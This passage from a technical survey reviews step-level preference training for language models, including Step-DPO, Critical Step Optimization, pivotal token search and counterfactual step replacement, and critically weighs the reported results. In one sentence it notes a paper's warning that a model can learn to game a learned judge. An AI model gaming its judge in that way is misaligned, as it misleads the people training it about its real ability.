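3. The model writes several new continuations from the problem and the correct steps before $k$. The researchers keep those that reach the right answer and take the first step of such a continuation as the preferred step.

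A right answer can follow from a bad step, so a person or GPT-4 may also check the preferred step. The loss is ordinary DPO on the two versions of step $k$, as in the earlier example of training on step three alone. The preferred step in that example was "3w + 3 = 18", but a successful continuation might instead begin with the equally correct "Multiplying out gives 6w + 6 = 36". The pair would then also teach the model to multiply out instead of dividing, although no judge expressed that preference.

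The judge only has to mark the faulty step, because the model writes the correction itself. Lai and colleagues compared this with having GPT-4 rewrite the step. A 7-billion-parameter model that scored 54.8% on the MATH benchmark reached 55.1% after training on GPT-4's corrections and 55.8% after training on its own. The researchers attribute the difference to the model giving another writer's text a very low probability, which makes that text hard to learn from. But the difference is only 0.7 points, about the standard error of a single score near 55% on the test's 5,000 problems.

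The dataset had about 10,000 pairs, and models with 70 billion or more parameters needed fewer than 500 updates. The best of them, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, rose from 69.4% to 70.8% on MATH and from 92.4% to 94.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. These scores were strong for mid-2024 and beat one version of GPT-4 on both tests. Gains on MATH ranged from 1.0 point for a 7-billion-parameter model to 3.0 points for a 72-billion-parameter one. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, one 72-billion-parameter model went from one correct answer to three and another went from five to four, but these changes are too small to show whether the training helped.

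The comparison with whole-answer DPO used 5,000 pairs. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 55.0% with DPO and 55.8% with Step-DPO. The 72-billion-parameter model started at 61.7% and reached 62.5% with DPO and 64.1% with Step-DPO. The larger model's result is reasonable evidence that pointing to the error helps, but the 0.8-point difference for the smaller model could easily be noise.

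### The case for training on every step

Researchers soon objected that training on a single corrected step leaves the rest of the solution unused. *CPL* (2024) grants that first-error pairs may be more accurate but argues that they cover too little of the space of possible solutions. It instead adds advantage estimates to the DPO loss, because the difference in advantage between the two steps varies widely across pairs.

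Xu and colleagues went further and trained on every step of both solutions. Their method, Full-Step-DPO, takes a correct and an incorrect solution and gives each step a weight based on its score $r_i$ from a process reward model. In the incorrect solution, the weight is

$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}}$$

The minus signs disappear in the correct solution, so the best steps get the largest weights. The constant $\gamma$ sets how much the scores matter. When $\gamma$ is zero, all steps count equally, and when it is very large, only the most extreme step counts.

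They also removed the judge. To train the reward model, they sampled 32 solutions per problem and labeled every step of a solution 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Each label is a very noisy estimate of the step's value, because the rest of the solution is one random continuation from that step. Even a harmless step like "Call the width w" gets a 0 in every failed attempt, but averaged over many solutions, such labels can teach a model to predict value. Generating them took 8.5 hours of computing on A100 chips. Running more continuations from each step took far more computing and changed accuracy by only about one percentage point when the resulting reward model was used to pick the best of 15 solutions.

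The next table shows accuracy on MATH and then GSM8K, in percent.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 / 77.7 | 24.8 / 70.7 | 28.9 / 79.6 | 30.5 / 81.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 32.6 / 78.5 | 23.4 / 62.3 | 31.8 / 80.1 | 35.0 / 82.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 51.7 / 86.4 | 51.7 / 87.3 | 52.9 / 86.6 | 53.2 / 87.9 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 53.9 / 88.3 | 20.0 / 27.3 | 54.9 / 88.4 | 55.4 / 89.3 |

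Full-Step-DPO came first in every row. On two further test sets, it beat the starting model in seven of eight cases, while Step-DPO beat it in two and did worse in five. These sets have only 385 and 272 problems, so each result is weak evidence by itself, but the overall pattern favors the every-step method.

I would not conclude from this that the other steps are worth training on, because the two methods differ in much more than the number of steps. Full-Step-DPO used 16 pairs of complete solutions for each problem, while Step-DPO used about 10,000 single-step pairs in total. For the Mistral and Llama models, Xu and colleagues also trained Step-DPO on the published dataset, whose steps those models had not written, and Lai and colleagues had found that corrections work less well when the model being trained didn't write them. Full-Step-DPO leads Step-DPO on MATH by 1.6 and 3.2 points for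 these two models, but by only 0.3 and 0.5 for the other two, for which Lai's team had published its own Step-DPO versions. Whole-answer DPO also badly hurt Qwen2-7B-SFT's performance here but slightly improved it in the earlier experiments, so the outcome must depend heavily on the data or the settings.

The weights also vary less than the description suggests. Xu and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.5$, and the scores lie between 0 and 1, so no step can weigh more than about 1.65 times as much as another in the same solution. If the reward model gave the failed rectangle solution exactly the values from the earlier table, the six steps would get 13.8%, 13.6%, 17.7%, 17.9%, 18.4% and 18.6% of the total weight, compared with 16.7% each under equal weighting. The faulty division gets slightly less weight than any of the three lines after it, because the scores track value, which keeps falling after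 the mistake.

This matters for the test that comes closest to isolating the effect of selection. Xu and colleagues varied $\gamma$ on the Mistral model and found that accuracy fell when it was too high or too low. They liken very high $\gamma$ to Step-DPO, since only one step in each solution counts. But in the rectangle example that step would be "The area is 275", which has the lowest value, rather than the division that caused the error. Poor results at high $\gamma$ may therefore come from selecting the wrong step, so they aren't evidence against selecting one step well.

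### Marked passages in long answers

Everything after the first error in a mathematical solution may depend on that error, but a weak third paragraph in an essay or report is usually unrelated to a weak first one. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) let people mark any passages they liked or disliked.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 write demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI research papers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered every question twice. Four annotators read both answers, highlighted passages, and ticked reasons from a list, such as a factual error, needless repetition or a lack of useful detail. They then chose the better answer overall. The dataset covers 277 answers, with an average of 4.7 disliked and 0.5 liked passages in each. The highlights total about 115,000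 words, or roughly 80 per passage, so a typical mark covered several sentences.

The same Llama model then revised each answer, fixing one disliked passage at a time from left to right and writing out the complete answer after each fix. An answer with five disliked passages becomes a chain of six versions, $a^0, a^1, \dots, a^5$. Each version after the first is preferred to the one before it, which gives five preference pairs. The researchers discarded and regenerated any chain in which a single step changed several places.

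These pairs consist of whole answers, unlike those in Step-DPO. The text before an edit is identical in both versions and cancels out of the DPO loss. The text after it has the same words but stays in the loss, because it follows a different passage in each version and its probability can therefore differ. DPO sometimes degenerated catastrophically on such near-identical pairs, a failure linked to the falling probability of the preferred text. For every kind of revision pair, the loss function that performed best on validation data was APO-down, a relative of DPO that suits closely matched pairs.

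The researchers compared several ways to use the feedback. Preference training started from a model already fine-tuned on the final revisions, except when it used ordinary A/B pairs, in which a person ranked two independent answers. The table gives Elo scores, which summarize the results of head-to-head comparisons.

| Training data | Elo, human judges | Elo, model judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 | 1355 |
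| Final revisions, supervised fine-tuning only | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary A/B pairs | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original against a version with only the first disliked passage fixed | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original against the final revision | 1612 | 1617 |
| Neighboring versions, cut to 277 pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
| Neighboring versions, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

The best method's human score is 169 points above that of A/B pairs, so it should win about 73% of comparisons between the two. The evidence is thin, with 263 human comparisons on 40 prompts and a 95% interval of 4 to 247 points for the difference. The gap was clearer in the model judge's 2,898 comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning on the final revisions had no effect by itself, so the gain apparently came from contrasting better and worse versions.

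Two rows compare fixing only the first disliked passage with using pairs from anywhere in the chain, with 277 pairs each. With human judges, the first method scored 1525 and the second 1620. There were too few human comparisons to settle which is better, but with the model judge the difference was 167 points. A trainer who always picks the earliest fault in an answer of this kind teaches the model a lot about openings and little about the rest. Judging only the first error is easier to defend in mathematics, because the lines after it usually carry the error forward.

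Training on one edit at a time, however, brought little benefit over training on a single pair that contrasts the original with the final revision. The difference was 22 points with human judges and 12 with the model judge, and neither was statistically significant. Feedback on particular passages helped, but keeping the edits in separate pairs mattered much less.

Marking passages added little time. The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair of answers, 36 seconds (9%) more than only choosing the better answer. The researchers calculate that their method is more than nine times as fast per preference pair, because each item yields about ten pairs instead of one, though they warn against simply counting pairs. The extra time was short partly because the annotators had already read two long answers closely, so marking a single answer on its own could take more than 36 seconds.

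### Two attempts at the same web page

Pairs can also come from a web agent's actions, because two attempts at a web task often reach the same page, whereas two attempts at a written solution almost never arrive at the same text. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes using a checker, which it calls a guardrail, to pass or fail every action the agent takes. Software then groups the actions from all attempts by web address, page content and goal. Within each group, it pairs actions that passed, as preferred, with actions that failed, as rejected.

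In Verma's example, the goal calls for a high-priority ticket. One attempt sets the priority field to High and passes, while another sets it to Low and fails. The pair covers only that choice and excludes the rest of the failed attempt, most of which was probably fine. Both actions are already in the logs, so no new sampling is needed.

The grouping ignores how each attempt reached the page. An agent that has already entered the delivery address and one that hasn't may see the same screen but need different next actions, so an action that passed in one attempt may not suit the other. The method also pairs every passing action with every failing one. A page with three passes and four failures yields twelve pairs, so frequently visited pages can dominate the data. The attempts come from a stronger model, Claude, whereas Lai and colleagues got better results from the trained model's own text.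 Verma reports no before-and-after score for the recipe. The only supporting figure, a loss of about 6.5% in success from pairing whole attempts, comes second-hand from work on a different method.

The recipe also depends on the checker. Comparing a form field with the stated goal is easy to automate, but judging whether an agent should search again or open the second result is much harder. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single agent action often isn't clear-cut, so trainers must estimate it from the eventual outcome. It also warns that a model can learn to game a learned judge, and recommends fixed programmatic checks where possible.

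### Misses and false alarms

Step-DPO requires the corrected continuation to reach the right answer, which protects it against some of the judge's mistakes. If the judge misses the bad division and marks step four instead, the model must continue from "3w + 3 = 36", and it can reach an area of 65 only by going back and correcting the error. With the values used earlier, it does so about one time in ten. The resulting pair trains the model to go back rather than write "3w = 33", which is useful even though the judge marked the wrong line.

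The procedure has no such protection against false alarms. If the judge rejects step two, which is correct, the model continues from step one and succeeds about 60% of the time, usually with the same equation in slightly different words. Training on the resulting pair then raises the probability of one correct step and lowers that of another. The procedure doesn't catch this because it tests the outcome of only the preferred step.

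False alarms do more harm when the real error comes late. A judge that reads from the top and stops at the first apparent mistake finds a real one at step $k$ only after accepting all $k-1$ correct steps before it. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, independently of one another, it reaches an error at step three 90% of the time but an error at step 20 only 38% of the time. The judge also gives no feedback in that round on a second, unrelated error later in the solution. If the final multiplication in the rectangle solution had also been wrong, the trainer would learn of this weakness only by sampling new solutions after fixing the division.

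### Steps that are wrong but harmless

Suppose that the rectangle solution began "Call the width w meters", although the problem is in centimeters. This mistake doesn't affect the final number, so its advantage is close to zero. A strict judge would mark it and stop, and the division in step three would never enter training. Looking for the first error is especially vulnerable to this because each solution gets only one mark, which can go to a trivial slip.

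The usual instructions don't exclude such slips. Annotators for *AutoPRM* (2024) looked for the first "significant" error, which Uesato and colleagues define as any step whose reasoning is incorrect, or any step that rules out the right answer unless the model later revises it. A harmless slip meets the first condition. *AutoPRM* then labels every later step incorrect as well, and would do so even if a confused unit were the solution's only mistake.

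Harmless errors can be worth marking. A developer may want sound reasoning for its own sake, and an error that does no damage in one problem may cause failure in another. Outcomes alone would not reveal such an error. But a trainer who aims for a higher success rate should want to know whether the marked step reduced the chance of success, and a judge who only reads the text can't measure that.

Some evidence suggests that the two standards usually agree. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) labeled each step automatically by how often continuations from it succeeded, then had people review 450 of these labels. The reviewers changed 46, or about 10%. However, they could see the automatic labels, and people judging the steps from scratch would probably disagree more often.

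### Disagreement between judges

Trained people differ over which steps are wrong even in mathematics, where correctness is clearer than in most subjects. Before the main phase of PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues gave candidates 30 test questions with known labels and accepted anyone who matched at least 75% of the labels. They kept mixing test questions into the work and removed labelers whose quality slipped too far.

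In the study of marked passages, all the annotators labeled a shared set of 100 items. They agreed on which answer was better with a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement on exact passages was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the mismatch in passages is not real disagreement, because nobody had to mark every fault, and an annotator might well endorse someone else's mark. That is plausible, but they didn't ask the annotators to judge one another's marks. Either way, the passages used in training depend heavily on who read the answer.

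Agreement also varies with the kind of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a language model to label the steps of a system that searches for documents and answers questions from them. Its researchers labeled 50 trajectories themselves and agreed with the model 84% of the time. When a frontier model audited the labels, kappa was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps, which were judged on whether they added useful new information. Reasoning made up 10% of the audited steps, so the last figure is rough. Still, a judge seems most reliable on answers, which a trainer could often check without one, and least reliable on the intermediate reasoning that step-level feedback is supposed to improve.

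Expense is the main reason to replace human judges with models. *ScalePRM* notes that PRM800K's 800,000 labels cover only 12,000 problems. Its own method has a model verify each step several times and combines the verdicts. Combining verdicts works well against random mistakes. If a judge is wrong 20% of the time and its verdicts are independent, a majority of five is wrong only about 6% of the time. But verdicts from a single model aren't fully independent. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of language feedback by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), reports that critique gets worse when the critic shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the text. If the judge, like the model that wrote the solution, tends to halve only one side of an equation, most of its five readings of step three will miss the error, so the majority vote will approve the step.

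## Finding decisive steps by trying an alternative

Reading a failed trajectory is an unreliable way to find the step that caused the failure. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar et al., 2026) cites a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs on which the best models identified the faulty step from the logs only 14.2% of the time. A trainer can instead replace one step, let the model continue to the end, and see whether the outcome changes. Replacing 3w + 3 = 36 with 3w + 3 = 18 should usually fix the rectangle solution, while changing "Call the width w" to "Let the width be w" should make no difference. This method requires a way to check the final result, but it doesn't require anyone to recognize the error.

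### Critical Step Optimization

Li and colleagues call their version of this experiment Critical Step Optimization (CSO). They applied it after SFT to CK-Pro-8B, an eight-billion-parameter agent that browses the web, reads files and calls other tools. One round of CSO has six stages.

1. The agent attempts tasks from its SFT data, and the researchers keep the trajectories that fail.
2. At every step of a failed trajectory, a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposes five alternative actions.
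3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also serves as the process reward model and scores the agent's action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. The step becomes a candidate if the agent's action scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.
4. The researchers insert each alternative that scored above 0.65, and the agent finishes the task from there.
5. If the final result is correct, the alternative and the agent's original action form a preference pair.
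6. The agent trains on these pairs with DPO, with β set to 0.5.

The next round repeats the process with the newly trained agent, whose failures may occur at different steps.

In stage four, the agent has to finish the task without further help, because if Claude finished it, success might depend on later actions the agent could not carry out.

The scoring prompt gives 35% of the weight to whether the action's code is correct and 25% to its relevance. The rest covers how well the action builds on earlier steps, uses the available information and is explained. The judge is also instructed to be strict and to expect most actions to score between 0.4 and 0.8. On this scale, a score below 0.45 is poor and 0.65 is only acceptable, so CSO selects steps where the agent did badly and a decent alternative existed.

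Small changes to the thresholds seem to matter little. With thresholds of 0.50 and 0.60, the trained agent answered about one fewer of the 103 test questions. Li and colleagues call these thresholds tighter and report slightly fewer candidate steps. This is puzzling, because any step that passes the original thresholds also passes the new ones.

They tested the trained agent on the 103 text-only questions of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and on 100 web research questions from XBench-DeepSearch. The table gives accuracy in percent.

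| Training after SFT | What it learns from | GAIA | XBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.9 | 23 |
| RFT | The agent's own successful trajectories | 34.9 | 20 |
| ETO | Claude's successful trajectories against the agent's failed ones | 38.9 | 22 |
| Step-DPO | Pairs at every step, ranked by the judge's scores | 38.9 | 25 |
| IPR | Steps from successful trajectories against matching steps from failed ones | 44.6 | 24 |
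| CSO | Pairs at steps where an alternative led to success | 49.5 | 29 |

Step-DPO in this table trains on every step, unlike the first-error method of Lai and colleagues that has the same name.

On GAIA, CSO answered about 51 questions correctly, IPR 46, and the SFT model 37. The standard error of a score near 50% on 103 questions is about five percentage points, so the gain of 14 questions over SFT is fairly convincing, but the lead of five over IPR could be luck. Li and colleagues base their results on three runs, which reduces the effect of variation in the agent and the web but doesn't add questions. On XBench, CSO beat the SFT model by six questions and the next-best method by four. CSO was the best method on both tests, which somewhat strengthens the case that its lead is real. The CSO agent also slightly outscored GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, which reached 45.6% on GAIA and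 27% on XBench, but stayed well behind its teacher Claude, which reached 62.1% and 41%.

### What the judge, the rollouts and the teacher contribute

Li and colleagues also removed the judge's filter and the rollout test in turn.

| How they selected pairs | Number of pairs | GAIA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores, then rollouts | 671 | 49.5% |
| Rollouts only | 1,967 | 48.5% |
| Judge's scores only | 4,126 | 43.6% |

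With the judge's scores alone, the agent trained on six times as many pairs and answered six fewer questions. Many of the judge's choices evidently didn't help this agent. Without the judge, the agent answered only one fewer question but there were three times as many pairs, so the judge mainly saves rollouts.

This table is probably also the source of the claim that CSO needs supervision at only 16% of steps. Li and colleagues never define that percentage, but 671 is 16.3% of 4,126. If it was calculated that way, it is the share of judge-approved pairs that passed the rollout test, and the supervised share of all the agent's steps is probably smaller. Either way, only the training set is sparse. Claude proposes five alternatives at every step of every failed trajectory and scores all six actions, which is denser scrutiny than an ordinary process reward provides.

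The improvement also depends heavily on the teacher. When both the preferred and the rejected actions came from the agent itself, accuracy was 42.7%, a gain of seven questions over SFT instead of 14. When both came from Claude, it was 46.6%. CSO is therefore partly a way to copy a stronger model at selected steps. In mathematics, however, Lai and colleagues found that a model's own corrections worked at least as well as GPT-4's. An agent that keeps choosing the wrong tool may need more outside help than a model that can already do basic algebra.

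The method also worked with other teachers. On GAIA's 39 easiest questions, the agent went from 18 correct answers after SFT to 21 with GPT-4.1 as teacher, 22 with the open model Qwen3-235B, and 24 with Claude. Using five alternatives per step instead of three raised accuracy on the full set by three points, but using seven brought no further improvement.

Li and colleagues also compared the methods over repeated training rounds on the same 39 questions. CSO reached 24 correct answers by the second round and stayed there in the third, while IPR leveled off at 22, a difference of only two questions. ETO improved at first but had fallen below the SFT model by the third round. The researchers plausibly attribute this decline to ETO penalizing every action in a failed trajectory, which makes the agent unlearn things it was doing right.

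### What one successful rollout proves

A language model samples its text at random, so a second attempt can succeed even when nothing important has changed. A success after replacing a step therefore does not prove that the original step caused the failure.

The model solves the rectangle problem 60% of the time. Suppose that rewording the first step as "Let the width of the rectangle be w" makes it slightly clearer and raises the value from 0.60 to 0.61. If a trainer puts the new wording into a failed attempt and runs one rollout, it has a 61% chance of succeeding, and the trainer would then label the wording a critical step. Correcting the division in step three raises the value from 0.10 to 0.95, so a single rollout from there has a 95% chance of succeeding. The experiment therefore confirms a decisive replacement only about one and a half times as often as a trivial one.

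Trivial steps are also likely to be far more common. Suppose that out of 100 replacements, 10 resemble the corrected division and 90 resemble the new wording. On average, 9.5 decisive replacements and 54.9 trivial ones will succeed, so only about 15% of the "verified" steps are decisive. Trying five alternatives at each step makes this worse, because if each alternative at a trivial step has a 61% chance of success, at least one will succeed 99% of the time.

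The experiment lacks a control in which the model also continues again from the original step. Suppose the trainer runs four rollouts from each version, eight in total instead of one, and keeps the pair only if all four originals fail and all four replacements succeed. The corrected division passes about 53% of the time and the new wording about 0.4%, so the decisive step is now about 150 times as likely to pass.

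The judge in CSO gives some protection, because a harmless opening line is unlikely to score below 0.45. Lucky successes are also rarer on harder tasks. If the 671 and 4,126 pairs came from the same trajectories, only about one in six of the judge's choices led to success. But Li and colleagues don't report how often the agent would have succeeded on a second try from its original action. If it would almost never have succeeded, most of the 671 pairs mark real improvements. If it would have succeeded one time in eight, about three-quarters of the 671 successes would have happened anyway.

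In CSO, Claude's action is always the preferred one and the agent's is always rejected, so lucky pairs do not cancel out. They push the agent toward Claude's habits even where those habits make no difference. Still, an alternative with a value of 0.8 passes the test four times as often as one with a value of 0.2, so the data as a whole favor better actions. Training can benefit from this even if many steps in the dataset were never critical.

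### Comparing success rates in Multi-Level Reasoning

Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026), in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, compare estimated success rates instead of relying on one outcome. Their system, Multi-Level Reasoning (MLR), divides the work between a planner and an executor. The planner writes a short description of the next step, such as "simplify the perimeter equation", and the executor writes the step in full. A separate small model summarizes the result for the planner, which can then change its approach. The planner and executor are the same language model, with a small set of additional weights (less than 2% of the total) switched on for planning and off for execution.

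The researchers first trained the system on about 80,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, then ran four rounds of preference training with about 3,000 problems in each. For each problem, they picked four steps at random and had the model write two candidates for each step (the appendix gives four candidates). Eight rollouts from each candidate gave an estimate $\hat g$ of its value. They kept the best and worst candidates as a preference pair only if

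$$\log \hat g(x, y_+) - \log \hat g(x, y_-) > 0.4$$

where $x$ is everything before the step, and $y_+$ and $y_-$ are the two candidates. They made pairs of plans to train the planner and pairs of written steps to train the executor.

To save time, a model with 1.5 billion parameters generated the rollouts for the easier tests, while the model being trained generated those for the harder tests. A weighting scheme called Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo corrects for differences between the two models. When they behave similarly, $\hat g$ is roughly the share of rollouts that succeed.

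Since the steps are random, only the 0.4 margin selects decision points. It requires the better candidate to succeed about one and a half times as often as the worse one. The logarithm makes this easy to satisfy when success is rare. A candidate with one success in eight passes against one with none, because the method replaces an estimate of zero with 0.001, but a candidate with eight successes does not pass against one with six.

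The margin also lets through many pairs that differ only by chance. With simple counts of successes, two equally good candidates would pass about 64% of the time if both had a value of 0.1, 49% at 0.5, and 4% at 0.9. Unlike the lucky pairs in CSO, these favor either candidate at random, so they add noise without consistently pushing training in the wrong direction. Xiong and colleagues checked how often their pairs agreed with estimates from 16 rollouts and found that more rollouts made the estimates steadier. They kept eight because the final accuracy was comparable with less computation.

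The next table shows average accuracy on two mathematics tests, a science test and a logic test. In this table, Step-DPO means the executor alone trained on pairs from MLR's rollouts.

| Training | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qwen-2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLR, SFT only | 35.8% | 49.5% | 42.2% |
| SFT, then whole-answer DPO | 42.0% | 53.4% | 51.6% |
| SFT, then Step-DPO | 47.8% | 60.3% | 59.1% |
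| SFT, then GRPO | 48.4% | 59.9% | 60.0% |
| MLR, SFT and step-level pairs | 54.2% | 66.2% | 66.1% |

MLR scored about six points higher than GRPO with every model, but the comparison was uneven. To save memory, the researchers limited answers to 4,096 tokens in GRPO training, while MLR could use 8,192.

The comparison with whole-answer DPO is better controlled because both methods used the same problems and a matched training budget. For the Llama model, switching from whole-answer pairs to step-level pairs added 7.5 points without a planner and 10.8 with one. The planner added 7.0 points when training used step-level pairs. These results are good evidence that comparing alternatives at individual steps helps, but they don't show that selecting pairs by margin identifies the decisive steps, because no ablation trains on the pairs rejected by the margin.

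*CPL*, which also searches for better plans, weights every pair instead of accepting or rejecting it. Its search builds a tree with five possible first steps, three continuations from each later step, and a maximum depth of six, and estimates a value for each branch. It pairs steps that have positive values with steps from the same point that have negative values. A pair's weight grows with the gap in value. At the start of training, the weight is 0.50 for a gap of zero and 0.88 for a gap of 2. If the search scores right answers as +1 and wrong answers as −1, a gap of 2 is the largest possible, so the most critical step counts less than twice as much as one that makes no difference.

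### Pivotal tokens

Microsoft researchers had already used success rates to search for decisive tokens. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes pivotal token search, which they used to train Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters. The method samples many continuations to estimate the chance of success before and after a stretch of text. If the two estimates differ by less than a set amount, it doesn't divide the stretch further. Otherwise it cuts the stretch in two and tests each half, until it reaches single tokens that sharply change the chance of success.

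The same search works on the steps of the rectangle solution. The value falls from 0.60 at the start to 0 at the end, which exceeds the threshold of 0.2, so the search examines the steps in between. The value after step three is 0.10, so steps four to six together lose only 0.10, and the search can skip them. The value after step two is 0.62, so the search can also skip steps one and two, which leaves step three. It does not need to measure the value after steps one, four or five. The search can miss a step when a rise and a fall within the same stretch cancel out, but any step it finds has passed the threshold.

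The researchers illustrate the method with a solution by GPT-4o, sampling 529 continuations after each token to estimate the chance of success. The standard error of each estimate is at most about 2 percentage points, so a jump of 20 points is very unlikely to be chance. The model began with a 31% chance of success. At one point it wrote "negative", although "product" was more likely, and the chance of success rose sharply. Later it wrote "(a", although "(b" was more likely, and the chance fell. Because the final answer was still correct, whole-answer DPO would reward both choices, and would reward the bad one strongly because it was so unlikely.

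Many pivotal tokens were not mistakes. In one example, cross-multiplying worked better for the model than multiplying both sides of an equation by the denominators separately, although both methods are valid. A judge who stops at the first error would miss this choice and many of the tokens that Meng and colleagues swapped between models.

The search used only questions that the model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, since pivotal tokens are rare in very easy and very hard ones. By the variance identity from earlier, an attempt at a question with a 50% success rate can contain at most about six changes of 0.2 on average, while at 95% the limit is about one.

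Each training pair contained one preferred and one rejected token following the same text. Training on about 250,000 such pairs, more than half of them from multiple-choice questions, raised Phi-4's score from 77.1% to 80.5% on MATH and from 47.3% to 53.6% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Training instead on about 850,000 pairs of whole answers, ranked by GPT-4o, gave 77.6% on MATH and 52.4% on GPQA. The two datasets covered different questions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selecting tokens. On a test of chat answers graded by a GPT-4 model, the whole-answer pairs gave 69.8% and the token pairs 66.5%. Training on both kinds in succession gave 75.4%, so whole-answer feedback was still useful alongside the token pairs.

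### Forcing an agent to use or skip a skill

Sometimes the alternative to a step is not to take it. In *Skill or Skip?*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) study agents that can call "skills", which are stored procedures or instructions for common tasks. A relevant skill can still do harm. In one case, a user wanted to buy stock at a limit of $150, but a skill for placing stock orders led the agent to look up the market price, $227.16, and use that instead. The order failed because the account had too little money.

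The researchers compared 513 pairs of runs, each with one run that had access to skills and one that did not. Access to skills turned failure into success in 13.5% of the pairs and success into failure in 8.4%, with no clear effect in the remaining 78.2%. Chance affected these shares, since each task was run only once per condition.

For training, they forked the agent's run at selected points. One branch had to use a particular skill and the other had to skip it, and both then continued to the end. They preferred a successful branch to a failed one, and the shorter branch if both succeeded. If both failed, they discarded the pair. Because both branches restart from the same point, each serves as a control for the other. CSO has no such control. Two single runs can still differ by luck. If each branch has a 50% chance of success, exactly one will succeed half the time.

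They forked runs at points where the model's next-token probabilities had high entropy, and combined the resulting pairs with pairs of whole successful and failed runs. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, an agent based on Qwen3-8B succeeded 78.9% of the time without skills and 75.8% with them before training. After three rounds of training, it succeeded 86.7% of the time and made 0.44 skill calls per game instead of 2.55. A fourth round lowered success to 85.2% because useful pairs had become scarce.

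In the ablations, training only at selected points gave mixed results. After one round, whole-run pairs gave 75.0% success, the high-entropy forks alone gave 70.3%, which was worse than before training, and the two combined gave 82.8%. Local pairs from skill calls alone raised success to 80.5%, but the agent then made 4.29 skill calls per game, and fewer than half of them worked. Chen and colleagues describe whole runs and forks as complementary, because whole runs keep the agent focused on the overall task and forks teach it when to call a skill.

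Choosing the forks by entropy made only a modest difference. With the same amount of training data, random forks gave 80.5%, and forking at every skill call gave 82.8% with about three times as much sampling. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of 128 games. If so, entropy beat random choice by three games. Most of the improvement over whole-run pairs seems to have come from the direct comparisons themselves.

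### Repairs that do not locate the cause

Bonagiri and colleagues replace steps to explain failures as well as to fix them. Their method, CausalFlow, uses a language model to generate three small edits to each step except the last. A step counts as causally responsible if any of its three edits turns failure into success, and the method keeps the successful edit that changes the fewest tokens. CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. The repair rate was highest on grade-school mathematics, at 52.4%, and lowest on difficult web questions, at 21.9%, where the agent had often failed to find the information it needed. In most of the repaired runs, only one or two steps were causally responsible, which fits the idea that a few decisions matter most.

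Some of these flips are less certain than they sound. For programming problems, the researchers ran the repaired code, but for the two web benchmarks, a language model predicted whether the repaired run would succeed. The researchers checked 30 repairs from each benchmark by hand and found that 90.9% and 86.2% were sound. The editing model could also see the correct answer, though it was instructed not to use it directly. Withholding the answer lowered performance on the difficult web questions by 21 percentage points. If that refers to the repair rate, almost no repairs succeeded without the answer. An edit that steers the agent toward a known answer is weak evidence of what the original step did wrong.

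Even a perfectly reliable repair may not locate the cause of a failure. In the rectangle solution, a trainer could replace step four with "Wait, half of 36 is 18, so 3w = 15 and w = 5". The solution then succeeds, and CausalFlow would identify step four as the cause, although the original step followed correctly from the mistake in step three. The experiment tests whether a better action was available, and a good enough action can correct an earlier mistake. CSO has the same ambiguity, since Claude may propose an action that corrects an error the agent made several steps earlier.

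Such a recovery can still be worth learning, as it was when a judge mistakenly marked step four, but the model then learns to repair the error rather than avoid it. Bonagiri and colleagues offer their repairs as data for preference training but report no training results, so the value of these pairs is untested.

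## Updating only selected tokens

Finding decision points with rollouts takes a lot of compute, because the model has to finish the task many times for each step tested. The model's next-token probabilities require no extra compute, since the software already calculates them whenever the model generates text or trains. Chen and colleagues used these probabilities to decide where to fork an agent's run. Other methods use them to decide which individual tokens can update the model.

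Reinforcement learning that updates only selected tokens still bases the reward on the whole answer, so the feedback is not sparse. But researchers choose the tokens in the hope that they mark decisions.

### Token entropy

The most common measure for choosing tokens is entropy. If the model gives token $v$ the probability $p_t(v)$ at position $t$, the entropy of that position is

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

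With natural logarithms, entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token, about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely, and about 1.39 when four are. The table gives invented probabilities for four positions in a solution to a rectangle problem, with each number counted as a single token.

| Position | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The end of a word | 99.9% and 0.1% | 0.008 |
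| The product 5 × 13 | 65 at 99%, a wrong number at 1% | 0.056 |
| The right side of the halved equation | 18 at 61%, 36 at 39% | 0.669 |
| The first word | Call, Let, Set and Suppose at 25% each | 1.386 |

For the halved equation, the entropy is 0.61 × 0.494 + 0.39 × 0.942 = 0.669. Entropy is calculated from the probabilities of all possible tokens at a position, so it is the same whether the model writes 18 or 36.

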